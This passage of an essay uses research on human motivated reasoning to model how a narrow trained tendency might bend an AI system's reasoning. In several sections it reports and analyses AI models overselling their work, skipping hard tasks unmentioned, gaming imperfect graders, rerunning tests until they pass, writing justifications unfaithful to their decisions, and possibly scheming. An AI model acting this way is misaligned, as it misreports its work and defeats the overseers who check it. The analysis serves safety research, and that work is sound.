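# Motivated reasoning in people as a model for how a narrow drive could bend an AI system's reasoning

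## What motivated reasoning is and what the comparison with AI claims

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Psychologists have studied it for decades in how people judge themselves, their health and their politics. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it as a model for one way an AI system could go wrong. They suggest that training could leave an otherwise cooperative system with one bad tendency, which then draws on the system's general abilities.

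An everyday example shows most of what the comparison with AI relies on. A man sincerely resolves in January to stop drinking, and he tells his wife. One evening in March he leaves the office and remembers that he is out of toothpaste, that the pharmacy on Mill Street stays open late, and that he could do with the longer walk after a day at a desk. All of this is true. But Mill Street also runs past the bar where he used to drink, and by nine o'clock he is inside it. He never decided to break his resolution or to deceive anyone.

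Here, a desire is a state that inclines a person's thoughts and actions towards some outcome. The person need not approve of it. A drinker can want a drink and wish he didn't. People tend to call an unwelcome want an "urge" and suppose it comes from somewhere other than their real desires. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes, who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, lists this among the human intuitions that look odd beside simple formal models of agents. In *Valence & Beliefs*, he groups welcome and unwelcome wants together because both steer what a person chooses to do and pay attention to.

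The standard distinction between accuracy and directional goals in reasoning comes from the social psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a directional goal is the wish to reach one particular conclusion. The drinker has an accuracy goal when he checks how late the pharmacy is open, and a directional one when he asks himself whether Mill Street is a sensible way home. Kunda adds that people cannot believe just anything they like. They need a justification that looks reasonable, and they don't notice that the wish determined which facts went into it. The drinker needed the toothpaste as a reason to take Mill Street because he would not have accepted wanting a drink as a justification.

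Motivated reasoning differs from rationalization, self-deception and scheming. Rationalization is explaining a choice or belief with reasons that did not produce it, as when the man tells his wife afterwards that he only went out for toothpaste. Self-deception is coming to believe, or continuing to believe, something against one's own evidence because one wants it to be true. The man deceives himself if he believes on the way that the bar has nothing to do with his route. The essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes the experience as a short-sighted judge of plans trying to trick a longer-sighted one inside the same head. Scheming is knowingly hiding one's aims from overseers as part of a plan to achieve them. The man would be scheming if he had decided on the bar at lunchtime and invented a late meeting to cover it.

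### Biased conclusions and recruited planning

The comparison with AI needs two claims about motivated reasoning in people, which are easily confused. The first is that a desire biases what a person concludes. The second is that a person's general planning ability gets used to satisfy the desire. This report calls the second effect recruitment, meaning a narrow drive's use of abilities, such as planning, that also serve many other goals.

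Either can happen alone. Suppose the man sits at home in March and concludes that his drinking was never really a problem, remembering the sober weekends and forgetting the bad ones. He then goes to bed without planning anything. His judgement has bent, but if the belief fades by morning, it will have had no effect.

Now suppose instead that he judges his situation accurately. He knows that one drink will become five and that he'll regret it, and he makes no excuses to himself. He still arranges his evening around the bar. He moves a phone call, eats beforehand, and takes out cash so that the bar won't appear on his bank statement. His beliefs are all accurate, and they need to be, because he would carry out the plan badly if he were wrong about when the bar closes or where he left his wallet. Recruitment works best when the person has an accuracy goal about means, even if he has sworn off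 the end.

On the original walk down Mill Street the two probably occurred together, which makes the case a natural example but also a little misleading as evidence. Byrnes suggests one reason they would: wanting an outcome keeps a person searching for ways to reach it, while dreading one makes the search feel like a chore, so it stops early. But experiments usually measure one thing at a time. Kunda's review, for instance, covers how motives affect forming impressions, weighing evidence and making decisions, and leaves out studies of how motives regulate behaviour unless the behaviour points to biased reasoning. Such findings support the claim about bias but provide little evidence about whether a drive can run a competent plan.

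When an AI system overrates its own work, a careful reviewer can correct its flattering report. But if a tendency in the system can also influence its planning, the system may act to keep the reviewer from checking where the problems are.

### How a language model acquires its tendencies

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it in two main stages, the first of which is pre-training. In this stage the model works through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that does come next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Repeating this over trillions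 of fragments gives the model most of its skills. Because people wrote most of the text, the model also learns to reproduce how people argue, plan and make excuses.

The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, an automatic test, or another model that imitates people's preferences, but it can only score what it can detect. If a research task has ten experiments and one is very hard, the model may score higher by skipping that one without saying so than by trying it, failing, and reporting the failure. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tentatively guesses that training has rewarded something like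 this on tasks that are hard to check.

Many current models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Reinforcement learning changes this text along with the answer, even when the grader scores only the answer. Overseers would like to read it as a record of why the model did what it did. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) points out that this reading assumes the written reasoning reflects the decision-making inside the model. The text could instead be a justification for a decision the model made for other reasons.

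Writers who disagree sharply about the dangers of AI give reasons to be careful about saying that a model which has learned to skip hard experiments "wants" to look successful. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at around 5%, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that language models predict text but don't want to predict it. His evidence is that a model which learns from its prompt that it can influence its own future training texts does not simply pick the most predictable ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the opposite view of the danger, observe in its online supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, that the computer Deep Blue played chess without any human-like passion for the game. They still expect machines that solve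 hard problems to pursue objectives doggedly, but they don't infer from this that the machines have feelings about those objectives.

The term "trained tendency" avoids this problem. It means a disposition that training has given an AI model, and it leaves open whether the model feels anything or represents the outcome as a goal. Such a disposition might consist of what Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions, often only in certain contexts. One example is a routine that makes a robot grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. A pattern has more influence the more the AI's actions would differ without it, and training selects some patterns over others.

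The trash-grabbing routine uses its own small trick and needs no planning, so it is also a reason not to assume that a narrow tendency will recruit other abilities. A bad tendency can do that only if the model contains general abilities that the tendency can direct. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on scheming, describes the usual picture in *Clean vs messy goal directedness* as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", so that changing the goal redirects the whole engine. He considers it a very open question how far real AI minds divide this way. If they are closer to a collection of separate routines, a narrow tendency might do harm only in the few situations that its own routines fit.

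### Does a cooperative model contain an adversary?

People who work in computer security assume that an intelligent attacker is looking for whatever flaw they missed. Yudkowsky has urged AI safety researchers to adopt this "security mindset". Pope objects that training a model to have good values usually involves no such attacker. Attackers adapt, so a computer defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, whereas a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time stays that reliable because gradient descent does not adapt to get around it. Users do attack models with cleverly worded prompts, but then the user is the adversary. Pope grants that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but argues that someone has to create it first, and that the mere possibility of creating it does not make today's work adversarial.

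The essay *Alignment will happen by default* makes a more empirical case for this side. It argues that models that exploit flaws in their tasks admit it when asked, and that nobody had, at the time of writing, observed a model scheming to take over the world. On the narrower question of whether models have lasting hostile aims, Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also considers the case unproven, because blackmail and sabotage by models in tests do not establish a stable objective of undermining human control.

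The drinker casts doubt on the inference from "no hostile aims" to "no adversary". He sincerely wants his rules to work, but he also looks for exceptions to them, and he knows them very well because he wrote them. If he makes a rule never to enter the bar on a weekday, he may agree to a colleague's farewell drinks on a Saturday. If he avoids bars altogether, he may take an interest in restaurants with good wine lists. A rule that would hold on 99 out of 100 randomly chosen evenings will hold less often in practice, because his wish for a drink influences which evening he chooses. This is the same adaptive pressure that Pope attributes to attackers.

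Several writers expect something similar in AI, though their confidence about the mechanism varies. Soares argues in *Deep deceptiveness* that general thinking skills, each harmless and useful by itself, can combine to serve an AI's local objectives by deceiving its operators, even though no single step looks deceptive. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare addiction with deceptive AI directly in *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*. Greenblatt says that, in his experience, recent models often oversell their work and play down problems. He calls this tendency to make work look successful, whether or not it is, apparent-success-seeking. He suspects that it comes from "subconscious" drives together with motivated reasoning and invented explanations, and doubts that it reflects coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage. Another Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*,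 attributes much of the danger to systems that only partly pursue reward or something close to it and are otherwise benign.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes the theory Pope developed with Alex Turner. It holds that human values are influences on decisions, built up by past rewards and triggered by particular contexts. A friend's smile is rewarding, so the thoughts that led to seeing the friend grow stronger, and the person eventually develops something like a drive for friendship. On this view, the drinker is an ordinary bundle of such drives. But Pope draws a hopeful lesson from people. He says no one's values survive every possible pressure, and what matters is whether a person steers towards or away from situations that would break those values. For example, many people who have given up drinking spend years taking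 a different street home to avoid temptation.

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides are describing different processes. Pope's 99% argument is about training, and gradient descent is indeed not trying to defeat its operators. The drinker illustrates what a mind may do after its drives have formed, so both descriptions can be right. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to bring the two sides closer by arguing that any learning system calls for a security mindset, whether or not it is trying to work against anyone. This stretches the word "adversarial" a long way, but it fits the research task above, where training can reward skipping the experiment even if no one was looking for that loophole.

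People still disagree about how seriously to take behaviour that falls between honest error and scheming, and the same observation can look reassuring or worrying depending on their view. Greenblatt, too, finds that a model which has left a task unfinished will typically say so at once if he asks, much as the drinker might tell his wife the truth if she asked him directly where he had been. Greenblatt counts it in the model's favour that it doesn't lie, but he also notes that it may have known, at some level, that it was stopping short and left this out of its report.

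### How far the human case can carry the argument

Human examples could show at most that a mind can sincerely hold an overall aim and still use its judgement or planning to serve a drive that works against that aim, without forming any hostile plan. One well-documented person would be enough to show this, and would refute the general claim that a mind without hostile aims never works around its own safeguards. Anyone who rests a case for AI safety on that claim would need a better argument.

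We could not infer from one human example how likely motivated reasoning is in language models. One relapse does not even show how often people keep their resolutions. Extending the comparison to models requires either a cause that both share or direct observation of models, and the shared cause is in doubt. Byrnes thinks that any practical general intelligence will have some motivated reasoning, but he links it to systems that can turn their full intelligence and motivation on their own thinking, and he does not count GPT-4 among them. Similar behaviour is weak evidence too. Greenblatt says he would consider a human colleague who behaved like the models he uses pathologically dishonest, but he warns that traits that go together in people need not go together in an AI. Training with a careless grader might have taught a model to hide unfinished work and nothing else, whereas a colleague who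 does this probably hides other things too.

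## Theories of how and why desires bend reasoning

If people and AI systems share a cause of motivated reasoning, it should show up in how desires affect reasoning, which psychologists were slow to study. Early researchers assumed that people believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s, critics replied that every supposed demonstration could be explained without desire. For example, a student who blames a failed exam on an unfair paper may be protecting her pride, but if she has passed every earlier exam, an unfair paper is quite likely. Kunda thought the dispute continued because researchers had neglected how a wish leads to a conclusion, and her 1990 article tries to explain the steps.

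### How a wish finds its reasons

In Kunda's account, people need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. To find one, a person searches her memory for facts and rules of inference that support the conclusion she wants, and she may combine what she finds into new beliefs. She accepts the conclusion if the result looks good enough and otherwise gives it up, however unwillingly. Everything she remembers can be true. She doesn't notice that she has been selective because the memories she would have found if she had wanted a different conclusion never come to mind.

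Some of the more direct evidence for selective memory comes from Kunda's work with Sanitioso and Fong. They led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall episodes from their own lives. People led to favour introversion recalled more episodes of introverted behaviour, and in another study they recalled them faster. Their memories also limited how much they could change their view of themselves. Extraverts shifted their self-view somewhat, but they still saw themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to favour.

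A wish can also influence which rule of inference a person uses. Suppose a witness to a hit-and-run says the cab was green. In this city 15 of every 100 cabs are green, the rest are blue, and witnesses name the right colour 80% of the time. If all 100 cabs had such an accident, witnesses would correctly call 12 green cabs green and would mistake 17 blue ones for green. So the chance that a cab called green really is green is only 12 in 29, or about 41%. People who answer puzzles like this usually ignore how rare green cabs are. But when Ginossar and Trope asked people to answer as though they were the green cab company's lawyer, those people took the rarity into account and gave considerably lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green.

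So a directional goal can lead people to a better rule than they would otherwise have used. Kunda cautions, though, that the make-believe lawyers may have looked for a rule that helped their client, or may have just thought harder and come across a good one. The experimenters would have had to check whether the lawyers dropped the rule when it hurt the client to tell which had happened.

Sports fans show how the need for a justification limits what people can believe. After a defeat, fans of the losing team lost some faith in it. But if Thomas Gilovich reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game, their faith recovered, and they thought their team more likely to win a rematch. The fans wanted to believe in their team in both cases, but only the fluke gave them an excuse they could accept.

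Kunda suggests that when people want to reach a particular conclusion, also wanting to be accurate could make them more biased, because they put the extra effort into building a better case for the conclusion they want. This was a conjecture, and in 1990 she knew of no serious attempt to test it. If she was right, we can't assume that an AI system will become less biased just because it reasons for longer.

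She also considers the possibility that the wish only leads a person to ask a slanted question, such as "Am I extraverted?" The rest of the bias would come from people's ordinary tendency to look for cases that fit an idea they are testing. Sanitioso found that people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than people asked whether they were introverted, although neither group had been given a reason to prefer an answer. If this account is right, a system could show much of the bias without wanting anything. For example, a language model asked to explain why an experiment succeeded might collect the signs of success and overlook other evidence.

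The same version helps to explain which remedies work. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both judge research more harshly when it contradicts them, and telling them to be objective doesn't change this. Asking them how they would have judged the study if its results had come out the other way removes the bias. Presumably they already believed they were being objective but hadn't asked themselves the opposite question. Kunda leaves open whether the wish does more, such as keeping people asking one slanted question after another ("Is the method faulty?", "Is the researcher incompetent?") until they get an answer they want.

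The body also seems to play a part in people's motivated reasoning. Psychologists have often induced people to argue freely for a view they reject, and afterwards their opinions shift towards what they said. The shift disappears if they have taken a tranquilliser, and shrinks if they attribute their unease to something else, such as an unpleasant room. Kunda proposes that people infer from the unease that some conclusion worries them, and that other cues could lead them to the same inference. If so, a system without a body could reason in a motivated way as long as something in it marked certain conclusions as unwelcome. But the one study she found of such other cues gave mixed results, and she calls the evidence for her whole account suggestive and mostly indirect.

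### When to stop looking

Kunda contrasts her account with an older one by Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues, in which people with different goals go through essentially the same reasoning but stop, or "freeze", at different points. This could produce a strong bias even in someone with a perfect memory. In a study by Ditto and Lopez, people took longer to accept a test strip's result when it was bad news, which suggests that they do stop at different points.

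Suppose a researcher hopes that a treatment works. Each observation is favourable with probability 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.4 if it doesn't. She keeps a tally, adding one for each favourable observation and subtracting one for each unfavourable one. She declares success when the tally reaches +1 but admits failure only when it reaches −3. She records every observation honestly and gives them all equal weight.

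To find how often she goes wrong, let *h*(*x*) be the probability that she ends up declaring success when her tally stands at *x*. Call the probability of a favourable observation *p*, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. Her next observation moves the tally up or down by one, so

*h*(*x*) = *p* · *h*(*x* + 1) + *q* · *h*(*x* − 1).

Rearranging this gives

*h*(*x* + 1) − *h*(*x*) = (*q*/*p*) · [*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x* − 1)].

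Each step up the tally therefore raises her chance of declaring success by *r* = *q*/*p* times as much as the step below it did. If her limits are +*a* and −*b*, the chance is 0 at −*b* and 1 at +*a*. Her chance at the start, where the tally is 0, is the sum of the steps below 0 divided by the sum of all the steps:

*h*(0) = (1 + *r* + … + *r*^(*b*−1)) / (1 + *r* + … + *r*^(*a*+*b*−1)) = (1 − *r*^*b*) / (1 − *r*^(*a*+*b*)).

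Mathematicians call this the gambler's-ruin formula, because it also gives a gambler's chance of reaching a target before going broke. If the treatment doesn't work, *p* is 0.4 and *r* is 1.5. With limits of +1 and −3, the researcher wrongly declares success with probability

(1 + 1.5 + 2.25) / (1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375) = 4.75 / 8.125 ≈ 0.58.

With balanced limits of +2 and −2, the same formula gives

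(1 + 1.5) / (1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375) = 2.5 / 8.125 ≈ 0.31.

So she wrongly settles on the good news 58% of the time, compared with 31% if she were even-handed about when to stop. Most of these errors come from her first observation, which is favourable 40% of the time and leads her to stop looking.

Her evidence still has its normal value. Each favourable observation multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she started at even odds, a tally of +1 justifies odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a belief of 60%. A tally of −3 justifies a belief of about 23%. If the treatment works half the time in cases like hers, she declares success in 73% of them and failure in 27%. Her average belief is then 0.73 × 0.60 + 0.27 × 0.23, or about 0.5, which is where she started. She can't raise this average by choosing when to stop, provided she believes only what the tally supports. Her mistake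 is to conclude "it works" and stop investigating when the tally supports only "60% likely to work".

Other people can be misled too. A colleague who hears only that she tested the treatment and it worked might assume that she used balanced limits, in which case success would justify a belief of 69%. An AI agent could mislead its users in the same way, without making a false entry in its log, if it reran an unreliable test after every failure but accepted the first pass.

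### Valence and the attention loophole

Kruglanski's account leaves open what sets the limits, and Kunda deliberately avoids the question of how the mind represents a motive. Byrnes tries to answer both with ideas from machine learning. In his account, the brain contains a world-model, a large web of expectations about what will happen next, which learns by prediction. When an expectation fails, the model changes, whether or not the person likes it. If you open your wallet hoping for cash and find it empty, you will believe that it's empty. Language models learn in a similar way during pre-training.

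The other main part of the account is valence, the brain's running signal of how appealing the current thought is. Thoughts with positive valence tend to stay and develop, while those with negative valence tend to give way to others. Valence also governs action, because people usually do what they find appealing to think of doing. Finding the thought of cash in the wallet appealing doesn't put cash there. But Byrnes sees a loophole, because valence influences where people look, what they read, whom they talk to and how long they stay with an uncomfortable idea, and those choices determine what the world-model learns from.

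Suppose a man has told his friends for years that their neighbourhood is safe, and one sends him an article full of burglary figures. He knows from experience that reading a good argument carefully sometimes changes his mind. Changing his mind about this would be embarrassing, so the article is unappealing before he opens it. He may sincerely wish he were the sort of person who reads such things, but he leaves the tab open for a week and then closes it unread.

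In Byrnes's account, the man avoids the article because he is good at foreseeing where an action leads. This small piece of competent planning keeps his belief biased. In this case, the same mechanism both biases the conclusion and uses the planning.

Byrnes illustrates the mechanism with someone who wants to open a coconut and doesn't know how. The person keeps the end of a plan in mind ("and then the coconut is open") and searches for a beginning that would make the whole plan plausible. They might think of a hammer, a rock, or the edge of a concrete step. Most of these ideas fail, which is unpleasant. But valence roughly adds up across the parts of a thought, so the appeal of the open coconut makes even the failed ideas pleasant enough to keep them searching.

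Suppose an engineer has designed a widget and tries to think of ways it could break. She has to keep in mind the possibility that it fails, which would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work. Each idea that leads toward that outcome becomes somewhat unpleasant too, so she is inclined to stop at the first excuse. Companies deal with this by hiring a red team, a separate group whose job is to find flaws. Its members would be pleased if the widget failed, so they enjoy the same search.

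This produces the researcher's lopsided limits without anyone choosing them. She keeps looking for reasons the bad results might not count but stops looking for problems with the good results, because only the first search is pleasant.

Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain how a narrow desire comes to direct long-range planning. A person eats a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, and it is much better than he expected. From then on, thoughts of eating it have a higher valence. A vague thought about cake sometimes leads to a plan for getting some, which sometimes leads to a decision, which sometimes leads to eating it. The brain learns that each kind of thought tends to come before the next, so the appeal spreads back from eating the cake to the vague thought, weakening along the way. When the person then thinks of ringing the bakery, that thought appeals to him more than idly imagining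 the cake, so he pursues it. He now uses his knowledge of telephones and opening hours to get cake, although he didn't acquire it for that purpose. The drinker's interest in Mill Street could have grown in the same way.

The account predicts that people will be least biased where their mistakes would soon harm them. Hardly anyone engages in motivated reasoning about whether they packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong. Mistaken political beliefs rarely have such a direct effect on the person who holds them.

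Byrnes has a harder time explaining why a parent whose child hasn't come home can't stop imagining injury, arrest or murder, since none of these thoughts appeals to her. Byrnes admits that this is a counterexample and explains it with involuntary attention. Anxiety, like a bad itch, keeps forcing her thoughts back to the same subject. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because valence can explain why someone avoids thinking about a danger and anxiety can explain why someone can't stop. We would need to know in advance which will have the stronger effect. Byrnes also supports the account mainly with everyday examples like these, which fit it well but would fit several other accounts too.

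In his account, feelings can also affect beliefs without making people avoid evidence, so even someone who has read all of it carefully could be biased. He suggests that the brain treats valence as another sense, like sight or smell, and uses it to sort things into categories. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts, and a stranger wearing one would then seem more likely to be dishonest. This isn't always a mistake, because bad things often do go together.

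### Reinforcement in the wrong place

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander starts from a similar idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose you travel to Lion Country and a lion mauls you. Ordinary reinforcement learning should then weaken the influence of the part of your brain that proposed the trip. But if the part that recognises objects learned in the same way, it would learn to stop seeing lions, because your day would get much worse each time it identified one. You would then fail to avoid them. Alexander concludes that only some brain regions learn from how well things turn out, and that the brain must protect perception from this kind of learning.

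Alexander explains motivated reasoning by arguing that the brain doesn't cleanly separate the machinery that learns from reward from the rest. If you notice a yellowish blob at the edge of your vision, you turn your head to find out what it is. Turning your head is an action, so its consequences can reinforce or discourage it. Opening a budgeting program is also an action that gives you information. Someone who suspects he is behind on his taxes can't train himself to believe that he has paid, because a letter from the tax office would correct him. But even if only 5% of the relevant machinery learns from reward, that could be enough to teach him not to check. Alexander speculates that the brain may handle new activities such as taxes and politics with a fairly random mixture of both kinds of machinery.

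Several readers thought that he had misunderstood reinforcement learning. A reader called Fox, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a good learner compares the actions open to it in its current situation. Running away is better than staying if there is a lion, and the learner needs accurate beliefs to know whether there is one. A system that learned perfectly from reward would therefore learn to see lions. Fox suspects that people leave letters from the tax office unopened because they hate opening them, and that their learning works as it should.

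Alexander answers with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. He feels clever when he sees a green arrow and foolish when he sees a red one, and nothing that happens later would correct him if he misread the color. If accurate vision depended on eventual rewards, he should start seeing green arrows on bad days, but nobody does. Alexander concedes that the visual system might still learn from reward in some broad way, because any change that turned red arrows green would probably ruin his eyesight in general. His example of desire affecting where he looked is more convincing. While on a diet, he walked through a friend's kitchen where there might be brownies, and found himself looking at the edge of the counter but avoiding the part where the brownies usually were, whereas a perfect learner would have either looked or not looked.

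Fox's objection matters more for AI. One reader asks how AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to check the hidden parts of the map when it might find bad news there. A plausible answer is that it began by imitating human players, who do check, and then learned from whether it won, so failing to check made it more likely to lose. A reward that depends on the final outcome can teach a system to look for bad news. But if the reward depends on what a grader notices, the system does better if it doesn't find bad news that the grader would have missed.

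Another reader, Gabriel, who trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, proposes that a thought gets a person's attention according to the probability that it is right multiplied by the value achieved if it is. Suppose a student who failed a test thinks there is a 20% chance that she was unlucky and an 80% chance that she doesn't understand the subject. If the first explanation would be worth 10 to her and the second only 2, the scores are 2 and 1.6, so she thinks about luck. Gabriel expects the value to dominate in abstract matters, where people get no clear feedback about the probabilities.

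Byrnes and Alexander agree that rewards affect belief mainly through the actions people take to find things out. Byrnes's account is easier to apply because it names those actions and explains why they go wrong, whereas Alexander has to assume that the wrong kind of mechanism handles some beliefs. Language models are a problem for both accounts because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights set in pre-training, and nothing in the basic procedure protects the weights that hold the model's knowledge.

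### What the bias might be for

Readers of Astral Codex Ten questioned whether the reinforcement learning explanation was necessary, since people argue more convincingly when they are sincere and so benefit from believing whatever suits their interests. Alexander replied that this explains why people are biased but not how. Similarly, animals can see because sight helps them find food, but that doesn't explain how their eyes work. He added that humans have only about 20,000 genes, most of which do basic jobs such as setting the flexibility of kidney cell membranes. Evolution therefore can't easily give the brain a new rule for self-serving beliefs, but it wouldn't need to if the bias were a by-product of reinforcement learning.

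Why people have this bias still matters for the comparison with AI. If the bias evolved because it was useful, AI systems should have it only where training rewards something similar.

One well-known theory is that reasoning is for persuading others. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber start from the fact that speakers can lie, so listeners have to consider how far to trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. If listeners won't take a speaker's word for something, the speaker can still convince them with an argument, which shows that the conclusion follows from things they accept. Mercier and Sperber hold that human reasoning evolved chiefly to produce and judge arguments. Someone preparing an argument has little use for points against it, so on this theory the tendency to collect only favourable evidence is part of reasoning's normal function.

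They also separate arguing from inferring. An inference is a process that takes a person from one belief to another, mostly without awareness. An argument is a statement of why a conclusion follows, and its steps need not match how anyone reached that conclusion. For example, a person can see at once that a colleague is lying and only then work out what gave him away. The same distinction underlies Howe and Carroll's doubt that a chain of thought can be read as a record of the model's decision.

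*Why Motivated Reasoning?* objects that much motivated reasoning has no audience. Someone playing the strategy game Civilization alone at ten in the evening tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour less sleep won't hurt. Even when there is an audience, the bias can harm the person who has it, as when he would gain most by apologising but insists that he did nothing really wrong. Mercier and Sperber have a partial answer, since they think people also reason in anticipation of having to defend themselves later. But the essay is right that nobody would have predicted the player's excuses from a theory about persuasion.

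AI training sometimes rewards persuasion, which is one proposed cause of motivated reasoning. A persuasive wrong answer can score well with a human grader, or with a model standing in for one, but being persuasive doesn't raise its score on an automatic test.

Von Hippel and Trivers argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them to deceive others. Someone who believes his own story avoids the mental effort of conscious lying and the risk of giving himself away. AI developers could create a similar pressure by penalising a model whenever its chain of thought mentions deceiving the user. Training would then favour a model that misleads people without writing down that it is doing so, whether or not anything in the model resembles belief.

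Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts this theory for cases where there is someone else to fool, but thinks psychologists apply it too freely. He argues that self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one inaccurate, and that the part of the mind with the accurate one must control what the other part learns. An inaccurate thermostat doesn't deceive itself, because it lacks this structure. Many people overestimate how attractive they are, but Pinker asks whether there is any evidence that they also have an accurate estimate stored elsewhere. If they don't, they are wrong but not self-deceived. The same test would be useful for AI systems. A model that overrates its work may represent the flaws accurately or may have failed to detect them, and we can't determine which from its report alone.

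The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole suggest that biased beliefs can be useful to the person who holds them even when they don't influence anyone else. In their account, people value some beliefs for comfort, such as the belief that they are healthy, and others because they help with motivation. A student with weak willpower may give up on a hard course that would have been worth finishing. If she overrates her ability, she may stay, and she can protect that opinion by forgetting her bad marks more easily than her good ones.

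Pinker directs his main argument at psychologists who hold similar views, but it applies here too. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying at those odds, but a person acts only when she thinks the chance is above 50%. She could deceive herself into believing the chance is 70%, but it would be better to lower her threshold to 30% and keep the accurate estimate, which she may need for something else. Pinker compares the self-deception to that of someone who always dresses too warmly and corrects for it by setting his thermometer to read five degrees too high. He will then dress correctly, but when the thermometer shows 35 degrees Fahrenheit, the real temperature is 30, and the potted plants he left outside will freeze.

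This is a strong argument about how to design a mind from scratch, but it is weaker against Bénabou and Tirole because their student can't simply lower her threshold. She gives up too early because the effort is immediate and the reward is distant, and knowing this doesn't stop her. A false belief may be the best remedy she has, though it could still mislead her when she decides what to study next.

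Reinforcement learning could favour overconfidence in AI models if those that rated their chances highly also worked longer and solved more problems. But training could instead increase persistence directly, without changing the models' estimates of their chances, which is the solution Pinker recommends. Nothing obvious in a language model's training corresponds to comfort.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defends rationalization as useful. He argues that when people invent reasons for something they did from instinct, habit or custom, they can extract useful information from their own actions, because habits and customs often contain lessons that nobody has put into words. For example, a hiker may always avoid a certain path because of a fall she has forgotten. When someone asks why, she says that the ground there looks unstable. That reason didn't cause her habit, but it may well be true,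 and now she can warn other people.

An action contains useful information only if its cause did. A drinker whose craving took him on a long walk down Mill Street could later conclude that he must enjoy long walks, and so take the same route again. AI models acquire many dispositions from training, which they might explain afterwards. A model that rereads its explanation later in the same task could be influenced by it. Whether the explanation contains anything useful would depend on what the grader rewarded during training.

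The bias may also serve no purpose. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues that it reduced our ancestors' chances of survival and reproduction, and persists because the human brain is recent and still full of faults. On this view, the brain's system for evaluating plans by their short-term results is much older than its system for evaluating them by their long-term results. The older system searches for thoughts that the newer one will accept, just as it searches for anything else that will feel good soon. The argument relies on the bias being recent, and Byrnes asks how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse engages in motivated reasoning. He considers the bias a natural default that needs no special explanation, much as nobody needs to explain why humans can't fly, so he expects it in capable AI too, though others dispute this.

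Another reader of the essay points out that people also overrate their lottery tickets, which seems to bring no short-term gain except the pleasant belief itself. The same reader likens motivated reasoning to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the scorer works. In both cases one process produces candidates, another judges them, and the first finds what the second will wrongly accept. A frightened child who covers her eyes may be doing something similar, since the danger is still there but the alarm has stopped. If the comparison is right, AI training supplies a direct cause, because a model that learns from an imperfect grader is under constant pressure to find the grader's mistakes. But that grader is outside the model. To match the human case, the model would also need an internal judge of its own plans and another internal process that had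 learned to get past that judge.

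## Experiments on biased judgement in people

Laboratory experiments on motivated reasoning mostly test whether a desire biases what people conclude. Experimenters give people a reason to prefer one answer and then check whether their judgements lean towards it. But people often already have grounds to believe what they want to be true, so such a lean doesn't prove that the desire caused it.

### Waiting for a test result

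In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez claimed to be testing people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Decision Science News' *When to Stop Information Search?* reprints a short description of the experiment.

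Everyone watched the same blank strip. People who thought green meant illness took the lack of colour as good news and soon stopped watching. Those who thought green meant health waited much longer to accept the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

A wish to be healthy would explain this, but so might ordinary caution. Suppose 5% of people have the deficiency and the test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Of 1,000 people, 50 have the deficiency, and 45 of them get a bad result. Another 95 of the 950 healthy people wrongly get a bad result. So 45 of the 140 people with bad results have the deficiency, or 32%, compared with 5 of the 860 people with good results, or 0.6%. Someone who only wanted to be right would have a strong reason to repeat the test after a bad result and almost no reason to repeat it after a good one. She would also wait longer for green to appear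 when it meant she was healthy, because she would expect to see it.

### Plaintiffs and defendants

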